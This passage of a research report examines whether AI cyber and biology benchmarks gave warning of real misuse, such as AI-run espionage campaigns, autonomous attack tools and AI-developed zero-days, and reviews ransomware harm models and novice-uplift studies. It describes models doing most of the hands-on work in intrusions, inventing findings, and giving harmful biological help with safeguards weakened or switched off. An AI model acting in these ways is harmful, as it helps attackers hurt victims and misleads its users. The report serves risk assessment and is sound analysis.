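| An AI agent finds an exploitable flaw in real software (SQLite) | Early October 2024 | Criminals' zero-day exploit, which Google believes AI helped develop | 11 May 2026 (disclosure) | 19 months |
| A model first completes AISI's 32-step network attack | April 2026 | exploit_agent, which automated only some stages of an attack | 16 November 2026 (disclosure) | 7 months |
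| OpenAI first treats a model as "High" in cyber | 5 February 2026 | GTG-1002 | Mid-September 2025 (detection) | −5 months |
| OpenAI first places a model at "Critical" in cyber | By September 2026 | None reported by mid-November 2026 | – | Not yet known |

### How closely the milestones match the misuse

Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google's security researchers built with Google DeepMind, found the flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related, unfixed mistakes (Google Project Zero, 2024). SQLite uses the column number −1 as a special marker, but one function treated it as an ordinary position in a list and wrote data outside the memory reserved for the list. The agent produced an input that triggered the error, and the researchers judged that an attacker could probably exploit it. SQLite's developers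 fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

Big Sleep's discovery was a demonstration on real software with no fixed test or score, so it is a benchmark milestone only in a loose sense. The kinds of flaw also differed, since Big Sleep found an error in how a program handles memory and the criminals exploited a logic error in a login system. AI tools had already found other kinds of flaw before Big Sleep, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. A closer match to the flaw the criminals exploited might therefore have come earlier, which would make the lead time longer than 19 months.

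A later date could also be justified. The researchers called their results "highly experimental" and thought a conventional testing tool built for SQLite would probably have worked at least as well. A forecaster who waited until AI agents could find many unknown flaws might have started counting in mid-2025, when CyberGym reported 34 zero-days. That would give a lead time of about 11 months.

The 32-step range and exploit_agent are a worse match. The range starts inside a company's network, while exploit_agent automated an earlier part of an attack, the attempt to break into websites through recently patched flaws. CVE-Bench matches this skill better because it tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. An OpenAI model scored 90% on it in February 2026, nine months before Google's report, and an earlier model had scored nearly as high.

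News reports also disagree about how much exploit_agent did. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not explicitly link the stolen data on the server to any exploit the system had written. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away.

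ARTEX, the free attack tool, is closer to what the range measures, because its agents can carry out several stages of an attack, including lateral movement. The FBI found that attackers had been using it since at least August 2026, which gives a lead time of at most four months. The May report from Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a possible earlier case, in which a suspected Chinese group used two agent systems, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents switched between scanning tools and checked possible flaws with little human oversight. Counting this case would cut the lead time to about one month, though it also covers only part of an attack.

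### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two cyber thresholds. Both refer to "hardened" targets, meaning systems whose owners have taken steps to make them difficult to attack.

- A model is *High* if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations.
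- A model is *Critical* if, with tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and it had placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical by September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, and treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

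OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm through the routes in its definition, and concluded that each had required three skills. It used professional-level CTFs to test whether a model could find advanced exploits, a cyber range to test whether it could automate an attack from beginning to end, and CVE-Bench to test whether it could work consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery. A model had to do well on all three to count as High, but OpenAI did not consider this sufficient, partly because the tests had no active defenders.

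The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short of High on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its CTF score, and scored 90% on CVE-Bench against its 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks, apparently three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. Its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Two of the three tests therefore barely distinguished a model treated as High from one below it, and 5 February is only a rough date for any change in ability.

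Other companies set different thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists six companies' thresholds as of January 2026. Anthropic's covers models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Amazon's applies when a model could help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The first of Meta's three thresholds is the automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best security practice. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold months before another's.

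### Whether GTG-1002 was a miss

Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group that had an AI model do most of the hands-on work in an espionage campaign, nearly five months before OpenAI treated any model as High for cyber capability. On its face, the High classification came too late to warn of this misuse.

The group used Claude, and OpenAI's High threshold applies only to OpenAI's models. But Claude would probably not have reached High, so applying the threshold to it would probably not have produced a warning in time. Claude reported passwords that did not work and sometimes invented findings, and OpenAI looks for consistency. Two months after the campaign, OpenAI still rated its own GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, although it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

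A stronger objection is that OpenAI's High threshold concerns more severe harm than GTG-1002 caused. OpenAI based its tests on attacks that had done severe damage, while GTG-1002 had a handful of confirmed intrusions and no published estimate of financial loss. People also chose the targets and approved the main steps. If High describes a model that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, GTG-1002 does not show that such a model existed in September 2025. Models will usually contribute to lesser harm before they reach a threshold set for severe harm.

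GTG-1002 also falls into a gap between the companies' thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum found that most thresholds cover either help for people with limited expertise or attacks that run without people. They generally do not cover highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. GTG-1002 was a capable group that automated much of the labour but kept the important decisions for itself. Such automation could let a group attack many more targets, even though novices gain no new ability and people are still involved.

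GTG-1002 is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI's tests measured ability badly. But anyone who took "below High" to mean that AI was not yet doing most of the work in any state espionage campaign was wrong. Lower thresholds could make this mistake less likely. Microsoft's framework, for example, has a Medium level for models that partially automate separate tasks, though even this level only covers help to low-skilled attackers.

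### How the choice of milestone changes the answer

Some of the problem comes from choosing High as the milestone. The following list compares different milestones with the same case of misuse, GTG-1002, dated by its detection in mid-September 2025. The first, third and fourth results come from Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*.

- A model scores 10% on Cybench (early 2024): about 18 months' warning or more
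- Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 17.5% on Cybench (August 2024): 13 months
- Scores on Irregular's hardest private tasks start to rise from near zero (mid-2025): two or three months
- A model scores 82% on Cybench (November 2025): −2 months
- OpenAI treats a model as High (February 2026): −5 months
- A model completes the 32-step range (April 2026): −7 months

Choosing a low Cybench score as the milestone can make it look as if benchmarks gave more than a year's warning, and choosing a high one can make it look as if they failed, even when every figure is reported accurately. The only way to prevent this is to justify the milestone without considering when the misuse happened. GTG-1002 used common tools, attacked many targets and relied on people for important decisions, so a middling score on practical hacking tasks is a more natural match than success on a full cyber range. That points to a date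 between late 2024, when most models were still below 25% on Cybench, and November 2025. The milestone could therefore have come anywhere from about nine months before the misuse to two months after it.

Comparing whole trends instead of single dates doesn't solve this problem, because two series that both rise will look closely related even if neither affects the other. If a steady upward trend accounts for 90% of the variation in each series and the remaining variation is unrelated, their correlation will still be about 0.9. AI misuse would therefore correlate with benchmark scores, but also with the number of paying chatbot users and the number of investigators looking for misuse.

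A more informative question is whether benchmark scores and misuse sped up at the same time. Cybench scores were fairly flat through late 2024 and rose sharply in the second half of 2025. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, average success rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Anthropic published its accounts of the Claude Code extortion campaign and GTG-1002 in the same half-year. This shared timing is better evidence of a connection than the fact that both trends rose, because many other trends did not change speed at that time.

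This is still only one coincidence, and it has other possible explanations. Irregular credits its results partly to better scaffolding, and tools such as Claude Code also made it easier for attackers to use models. If better tooling drove both trends, benchmarks would still be useful for forecasting misuse if the scores rose first. But scores and misuse rose almost together, which left little time to prepare.

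### The four tests applied

The milestone came first in two of the three completed pairs. The order of the zero-day pair is secure, since the criminals would have had to start work before October 2024 to reverse it. The order of the range pair is less certain, because it would reverse if Exploit_agent had started before April 2026, and no published date rules that out. For GTG-1002, the order depends on which milestone is used. Undemanding milestones therefore came before misuse, but demanding ones often did not.

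The three known lead times from benchmark milestone to misuse average seven months, but they are spread over two years and have a standard deviation of 12 months. If they were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval would put the next case of misuse anywhere from more than four years before its milestone to about five and a half years after it. They are not a random sample, and three cases are very few, but the calculation shows that the average is a poor guide to the next lead time.

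Benchmark rankings of models have been a poor guide to which models attackers use. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 led the tests in spring 2026, but the misuse cases Anthropic published involved its weaker models, and ARTEX users favoured DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. Benchmarks do better at ranking skills. Attackers have made more visible use of AI on patched flaws than on zero-days, as the BountyBench results would suggest. However, many attackers also wanted help disguising malware, which most tests do not cover.

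*Size.* None of the completed pairs can test this, because nobody has published an estimate of the losses in any of the three cases.

### The effect of restricted access

The poor ranking result may reflect safeguards more than the quality of the tests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI also trained the new model to refuse clearly malicious requests and limited its advanced cyber abilities to trusted users. A criminal who signed up for GPT-5.3-Codex might get much of their help from GPT-5.2. An attack made this way would be poor evidence for judging the newer model's 90% score on CVE-Bench.

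Anthropic likewise restricted access to Mythos Preview. The absence of documented attacks with it could mean that the range results were accurate and the restrictions worked, that the range exaggerated the model's ability, or that criminals were satisfied with cheaper tools. There is no way to tell which from the absence of attacks alone, so this case should not count as a false alarm.

Restricted access also changes what a lead time measures:

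Lead time = time until attackers get access + time until they use the model successfully and someone documents it

The first term is close to zero if anyone can use the model on the day of the test result. For a restricted model, it lasts until somebody steals access, the developer loosens the restrictions, or another developer releases an equally capable model. Suppose a restricted model reaches a milestone in April, an open-weight model matches it in November, and the corresponding attacks begin the following February. The lead time is ten months from the restricted model and three months from the open-weight one. A forecaster who used this case to predict ten months' lead time would expect attacks seven months too late if the next such model were open from the start.

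This especially affects the range pair. Exploit_agent used several models, including some that ran on the operator's own hardware, and there is no sign that Mythos Preview was among them. The April result therefore did not give exploit_agent's operator a new ability. At most, it indicated what cheaper and less protected models might do some months later. How useful that is as a warning depends on how quickly those models catch up.

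### What open-weight models could reveal

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models on its cyber tests. At that pace, an open-weight model would match the April results of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though Epoch AI warned that the gap might be longer in this case. When that happens, a model without access restrictions will have the same score as Mythos Preview had under restricted access.

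If network-wide attacks by AI agents are rare until the open-weight model appears and increase soon after, access was probably the main obstacle and the range was measuring a real danger. If a year passes with no increase, results on the range probably exceeded what models can do against active defenders, or criminals had no need for that ability. If such attacks become common before any open-weight model can complete the range, attackers would have made up for weaker models with better scaffolding, human help or easier targets, and the milestone would have come too late to give warning.

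The comparison would be imperfect because software developers with early access to the stronger model can use it to find and repair flaws, so the open-weight model may arrive when targets are harder to attack. An accurate benchmark could then seem to have overstated the danger. Equal scores may also not mean equal ability, because public test solutions can end up in a model's training data. Private tasks that neither model's developer has seen would allow a better comparison.

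AI companies' usage records do not cover open-weight models that criminals run on their own machines, so investigators would have to rely on decoy systems and on seized or exposed attack servers. If the FBI repeated its examination of attackers' ARTEX systems after each major open-weight release, the results would show how quickly attackers adopt new models.

### How much warning the benchmarks gave

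The best evidence that tests gave useful warning comes from cases where people linked a skill to a type of misuse before that misuse happened. The Frontier Model Forum reported on 13 February 2026 that nearly every member company treated the discovery of zero-days as a major sign of danger. Most also had a threshold for attacks that run with little or no human involvement. Google reported the criminals' AI-developed zero-day three months later, and exploit_agent nine months later. The companies had chosen both skills without knowing about either case, so hindsight does not explain the match.

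Irregular also gave a fairly specific warning soon after Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002. It found that models were good at individual hacking tasks but struggled to follow a long plan, remember the state of a network and recover from dead ends. It expected better tools and scaffolding to change how much of an intrusion models could support. Within a year, attackers were using ARTEX and similar systems, which coordinate groups of agents and adjust their tactics in response to what happens. A company that had responded to the 2025 scores by installing patches faster would have been better prepared for those attacks.

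However, the most important early case came before the benchmark milestones. When GTG-1002 began its campaign, no model had completed AISI's range and OpenAI had not treated any as High. Irregular published its account of the jump in scores after the campaign. The warnings from early 2026 were right about the skills but gave no dates, and attackers were already interested in both skills, so a case of each kind was likely eventually. The benchmarks also did not indicate that attackers would prefer cheap models, or that criminals would use AI to work out how much a victim could pay.

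Even close observers had trouble judging the timing. Only about two months before their report on exploit_agent, Google's researchers wrote that they had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks, although they had access to investigations and usage records as well as test results.

The evidence that benchmarks warn of misuse is convincing about which skills attackers would use, but much weaker about when they would use them. It is strong enough to justify inexpensive precautions that help regardless, such as faster patching. But GTG-1002 shows that serious misuse can come before models reach a particular score, so the evidence doesn't justify waiting for that score before putting safeguards in place.

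Google's latest prediction allows a fairer check than any of the pairs above, because Google made it in advance. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to appear between mid-February and mid-May 2027, roughly five to eight months after OpenAI placed a model at Critical. People could disagree about which attacks are "sophisticated", so a forecaster who wants a clear result should decide now how many stages the agents must complete without help, how well defended the target must be, and what evidence would count.

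## Risk models that convert test scores into expected harm

Dates can show whether a milestone came before misuse, but a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to know how much harm to expect. Several researchers have tried to estimate that harm, and they disagree about how much benchmark scores can help.

### Who will use an ability, and to what effect

In 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda considered a test score only part of a risk assessment and proposed assessing each use of AI separately. They listed four factors that affect adoption (lower cost, wider reach, less training and evasion of defences) and three that affect the damage: how capable and destructive the adopters are, whether defenders are unprepared for that kind of attack, and whether people who previously lacked the skill can now carry it out.

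Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried this on chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. Three leading models of the time complied with 90 to 99% of the 100 test requests and answered 33 to 55% correctly. Despite these scores, they rated the risk as moderate, because the chatbots mostly helped people who already had some expertise use known techniques faster. They expected the risk to grow if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate, or if someone released a tool that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. They also noted that AI agents still took "immense skill" to build, and that misuse might spread once they became easier to build.

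The spread of ARTEX, the free attack tool, supports much of this. With ARTEX, users no longer needed to build a system of agents, and cost and accessibility seem to explain their preference for cheap DeepSeek models better than benchmark rank does.

Evasion has mattered less than the framework suggests, since attackers adopted such tools even though they are easy to notice. Lukošiūtė and Swanda never claimed that a tool needs all four advantages, but they gave no weights for trading one against another. Without weights, people can use the framework to explain either adoption or its absence after the fact. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own example, AI-written phishing emails seemed to have all four advantages, yet the pair found little sign of adoption at the time.

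Later events also suggest that Lukošiūtė and Swanda undervalued ability tests. AI models' scores on hacking tests and documented misuse both rose sharply in the second half of 2025, and AI companies had identified zero-day discovery as a danger before Google reported a criminal case of it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda anticipated this objection and conceded that broad testing might give early warning of uses nobody had predicted, but they argued that researchers have limited time and must decide which abilities to study first.

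### A ransomware scenario without AI

Murray and colleagues went further in December 2025 and quantified each factor. Their nine scenarios each combine a type of attacker, target and method, and range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit stealing weapons designs. For each scenario, they estimated yearly harm without useful AI, then asked how the estimate would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model with a given benchmark score.

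The most detailed scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies with 75 to 250 employees and fairly basic security. The attackers are gangs of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. They exploit a known flaw in a company's public-facing software, copy its data, encrypt the originals and threaten to publish the copies.

Murray and colleagues assumed ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. They treated finding a target and obtaining tools as certain to succeed, and estimated the chance of passing each later stage given success at the one before:

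| Stage | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Explore the network | 85% |
| Move to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Keep remote control | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% |

Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. About 30% of victims then pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which works out at $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of $815,000. With that figure rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

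10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the gangs' ransom income to the roughly 3,000 people they think work in this trade. They got $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments in 2024.

The estimate of the number of attempts is less reliable. They calculated it in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. The two higher figures assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the 6.4% success rate from their own table, those figures become roughly 550 and 625, both above the 500 that they treated as a high estimate. Using 550 instead of 200 would nearly triple the baseline, which doesn't yet include any effect of AI.

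### Adding the benchmark scores

Murray and colleagues then linked each factor to a benchmark. They used BountyBench, which contains flaws from real software, to estimate the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the early stages of the attack. They used Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks, for lateral movement, encryption, ransom negotiation and damage. From each benchmark they picked tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, estimators imagined an AI model that could solve it and all easier ones, and then gave new values for the linked factors.

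Real AI models do not solve tasks strictly from easiest to hardest, so researchers have to convert a model's score into a position on the difficulty scale. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues used a language model to rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best agent they knew of had found the flaws in tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whose ranks add up to 113. They treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The estimators were therefore assessing a hypothetical AI with quite different strengths from the real one.

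Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For each value, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. For the other eight scenarios, Claude's answers were the only estimates of AI's effect.

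Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human estimates implied a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. The close agreement on probabilities is only weak evidence that either set is accurate, since Claude may have learned from the same published opinions that the experts had read.

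The table below uses Claude's most likely value for each factor. "Late 2025" means the best scores Murray and colleagues had found at the time, and "saturated" means an AI model that solves the hardest tasks they used. The chances of success and yearly harm in the last two columns come from multiplying the most likely values, the same method used for the baseline, and are not in their paper.

| Factor | Without AI | Late 2025 | Saturated |
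|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly harm | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

On these figures, harm rises to 2.5 times the baseline with late-2025 AI and 5.7 times with AI that saturates the benchmarks. On a log scale, where the factors add instead of multiplying, better odds of success account for a little under half of the larger rise, extra gangs for a third, and additional attempts and costlier damage for the rest. A hacking test bears most directly on the odds of success.

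Multiplying single values hides the uncertainty, so Murray and colleagues also ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They turned each estimator's ranges into probability distributions, drew a random value for every factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each run used only one estimator's answers, so no run combined one person's pessimism about break-ins with another's optimism about damage.

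With Claude as the estimator, the most likely yearly harm was $103 million for late-2025 AI and $196 million for AI that saturates the benchmarks. The first figure is not comparable with the baseline, so the fact that they are almost equal doesn't show that AI had no effect. Multiplying several uncertain quantities produces a few very high results, which pull the average well above the most likely result. The baseline came from a single multiplication, so it has no gap between the two.

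The middle 90% of results ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion for late-2025 AI, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion for AI that saturates the benchmarks. Moving from the first level of AI to the second roughly doubles the most likely harm, but the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom at the first level and about 100 times at the second. The simulation supports the claim that better AI increases harm in this scenario, but it provides very little information about how much. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

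The scale also stops at the hardest task, so the method assigns the same expected harm to an AI model that solves that task and to any stronger model released later.

### Where the other scenarios look doubtful

Late-2025 AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. It reduced expected harm in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. Claude's reasoning was that unreliable AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction is a statistical artifact, because Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the very high values and lowered the average.

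The GTG-1002 espionage campaign partly tests the second result. Claude misled the group, but the group still relied on it for most of the hands-on work, which would be unlikely if Claude were a net hindrance. The comparison is loose because the scenario concerns malware that keeps rewriting itself inside a weapons manufacturer.

### Whether real attacks could replace the guesses

The weakest part of the calculation is the step from a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success, which rests on judgement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two, and the connection is sometimes hard to see. For example, they tied ransom negotiation to Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of the quality of the encryption, but many of the experts found it hard to generalise from those tasks to extortion.

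Even for technical stages, the experts disagreed about what a score implied, and more benchmark results would not settle the disagreement. Some thought that an AI able to solve Cybench's hardest tasks, which require long chains of trial and error, would help a great deal with lateral movement. Others replied that trial and error sets off alarms, and that an AI would struggle to improve on what skilled people already do.

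Observed attacks could show whether AI raises success rates if investigators recorded every attempt, how far it got, which AI model the attacker used, and similar attempts made without AI. If the true success rates were 6.4% without AI and 14.1% with it, as in the table, a comparison would need about 240 independent attempts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ConnectWise attack alone involved more than 2,250 customer environments, but all of those attempts depended on the same way in, so they tended to succeed or fail together. Several hundred attempts from many separate campaigns would be far more useful.

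The ConnectWise attackers got into about 7% of their targets. This is close to the 6.4% baseline only by coincidence, because the baseline counts attacks that go on to steal and encrypt data, not just break-ins. The baseline also starts with companies that have a flaw the attackers already know about, and for those companies it puts the success rate of a break-in alone at 60%.

Decoy networks could supply better data for the early stages of an attack, since they record failures as well as successes and researchers can hold their defences constant. Data on ransom payments and recovery costs would have to come from victims or their insurers. A sensible first step would be to use decoy data for the stages that decoys can measure and keep expert judgement for the others.

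Real attacks would also depend on how defenders respond to AI and whether attackers can get access to its dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues assumed no response and full access, but they suggest that later versions of their risk model could multiply the estimated harm by the probability of access. If only one gang in ten could use the AI in the "saturated" column, the added harm would fall from $486 million to roughly $49 million. For an AI model under restricted access, such as Mythos Preview, this probability could matter more than any benchmark score.

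### Setting thresholds with Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start with the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. They reviewed AI companies' cyber thresholds and found that many rely on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence. Few contain numbers. One exception is the AI company Magic's threshold, which includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days.

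Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. New evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities throughout the diagram. Murray and colleagues had already put their scenarios in this form, with benchmark scores at one end and dollars of damage at the other. Jackson and colleagues want to add other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse a model and reports of what attackers are doing, and to keep updating the result. They illustrate the approach with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold.

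In an invented example, analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model would greatly help intruders. The model passes a test that 80% of dangerous models and 40% of other models pass, which raises the probability to 33%. If it passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the probability rises to 50%. But if the second test uses nearly the same tasks as the first, passing it adds almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 33%. Analysts who use a network have to draw that overlap, so they are less likely to count the same evidence twice. A documented attack that is six times as likely if the model is dangerous would raise the probability from 33% to 75%.

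A risk model's estimate still depends on how analysts describe the evidence. Jackson and colleagues write that GTG-1002 operated with minimal human oversight, while Anthropic reports that people approved each major step. Using the first description in the model would make AI look more independent than the evidence supports.

Someone also has to decide which number should trigger action. In the simulation for late-2025 AI, the most likely yearly harm was $103 million, but there was more than a 5% chance that it exceeded $1 billion. That result would have reached a threshold of "a 5% chance of $1 billion" but not one of "$1 billion in the most likely case". The 5% threshold is better suited to rare disasters, but it is easier to reach when the estimators are less certain. A company could avoid reaching it by choosing overconfident experts, or by using Claude, whose estimates varied less than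 those of the human experts. Whoever sets a threshold of this kind should therefore specify in advance who will make the estimates.

### A forecast about weakly defended organisations

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (August 2025), Murphy and Stone forecast "a dramatically increased number of attacks in the near future" without relying on any benchmark. They expected the attacks to fall most heavily on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which have old software and few security staff and are slow to install patches. Such organisations are common. In British government figures they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

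Murphy and Stone argue that these organisations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. An attack is worth making when the chance of success multiplied by the likely takings exceeds the cost. If a small company offers a 5% chance of $10,000, an attempt is worth $500 on average. That is too little for a criminal who must spend $2,000 on skilled labour, but enough for one who can use an AI agent for $100. The number of attacks could therefore rise sharply even if AI never becomes better at hacking than people are. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to shorten the time attackers need to develop exploits, which would do the most harm to organisations that are slow to patch.

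The ransomware scenarios give a similar result. Claude's estimates implied large increases in successful attacks on small companies and only modest increases for large ones. These are a second estimate and don't confirm the forecast, because they include no observations from after it was made.

Events since then are consistent with the forecast but do not test it well. ARTEX made it cheap to attack many organisations at once, and the number of already-public flaws that attackers exploited each month roughly doubled in 2026. Neither fact shows whether weakly defended organisations suffered more than others. The forecast is also hard to score because Murphy and Stone did not say how large an increase would be "dramatic" or when the "near future" ends.

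A fair test would follow the same organisations over time, grouped by how quickly they patched in 2025. The forecast would look right if, by 2027, intrusions had at least doubled among slow patchers and grown much less among fast ones. A similar rise in both groups would suggest a general increase in crime, or better detection, rather than the change in costs Murphy and Stone describe. If cheap attack tools spread and slow patchers saw no increase in intrusions, the forecast would be wrong.

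The British government's yearly survey could provide part of the data. In 2025, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, according to figures that Murray and colleagues reproduce. If attacks struck all businesses at random and at the same rate, this would mean an average of 0.56 attacks each. Doubling that average would raise the share affected to 68%, a change that would be easy to detect. But the survey counts phishing emails as attacks, so researchers would have to separate out actual intrusions, and businesses may get better at noticing intrusions. Researchers could avoid relying on what businesses notice by setting up decoys that imitate a small company's unpatched server, provided that they left the decoys unchanged from year to year.

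## The evidence on AI and biological attacks

Murray and colleagues could compare their ransomware model with an outside estimate of ransom payments. Nobody has similar figures for biological attacks, so estimates of how much AI adds to the danger come mainly from tests of AI models, trials with volunteers and expert forecasts.

### Tests of biological skill

The best-known forecast uses the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. For each question, the model must pick out all the correct statements from a list of four to ten (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A model that guessed would therefore get a question right between 0.1% and 6% of the time, depending on the length of the list.

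In 2025 the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. Virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

The scoring makes this gap look larger than it is, because one wrong judgement makes the whole answer count as wrong. If every question had seven statements and each judgement were independent, o3's score of 43.8% would mean it judged 89% of statements correctly, and the virologists' 22.1% would mean they judged 81% correctly.

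SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, combines several tests into its Bio Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The tests range from troubleshooting experiments to writing code for laboratory machines. The index has no pass mark, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that dangerous ability will emerge gradually, without a clear threshold. Scores have risen across generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse risky questions.

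Counting refusals as failures makes the index harder to interpret. Suppose an old model answers every question and gets 60% right, while its successor refuses 40% and gets 80% of the rest right. The successor scores 48%, although it knows more. That score is a fair guide to what an ordinary user can get from the model, but it understates the danger from someone who can get around the refusals.

A test published in September 2026 suggests that models still have trouble directing laboratory research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. It marked the answers against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the weakest agent met 18.4%.

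The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given one-sentence hints, they showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but a novice who doesn't know what hint to give would get little benefit from that knowledge. The marking may be harsh, since an agent could lose marks for proposing a sensible experiment that the laboratory had not chosen. The tasks are also unrelated to weapons.

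Models have done better on narrower technical work. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent tested on ABC-Bench beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders and automating laboratory work. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running code written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Such a robot could replace some manual skill, but its user still needs the machine and the materials.

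### Novices working at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use such abilities. They gave participants biology problems that required only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

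Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The study was small, with ten participants from outside science and engineering and 47 with technical backgrounds.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so participants were not using the models' full capabilities. Safeguards did little to hinder participants, as 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

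### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of practical help took place in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had their safety filters switched off.

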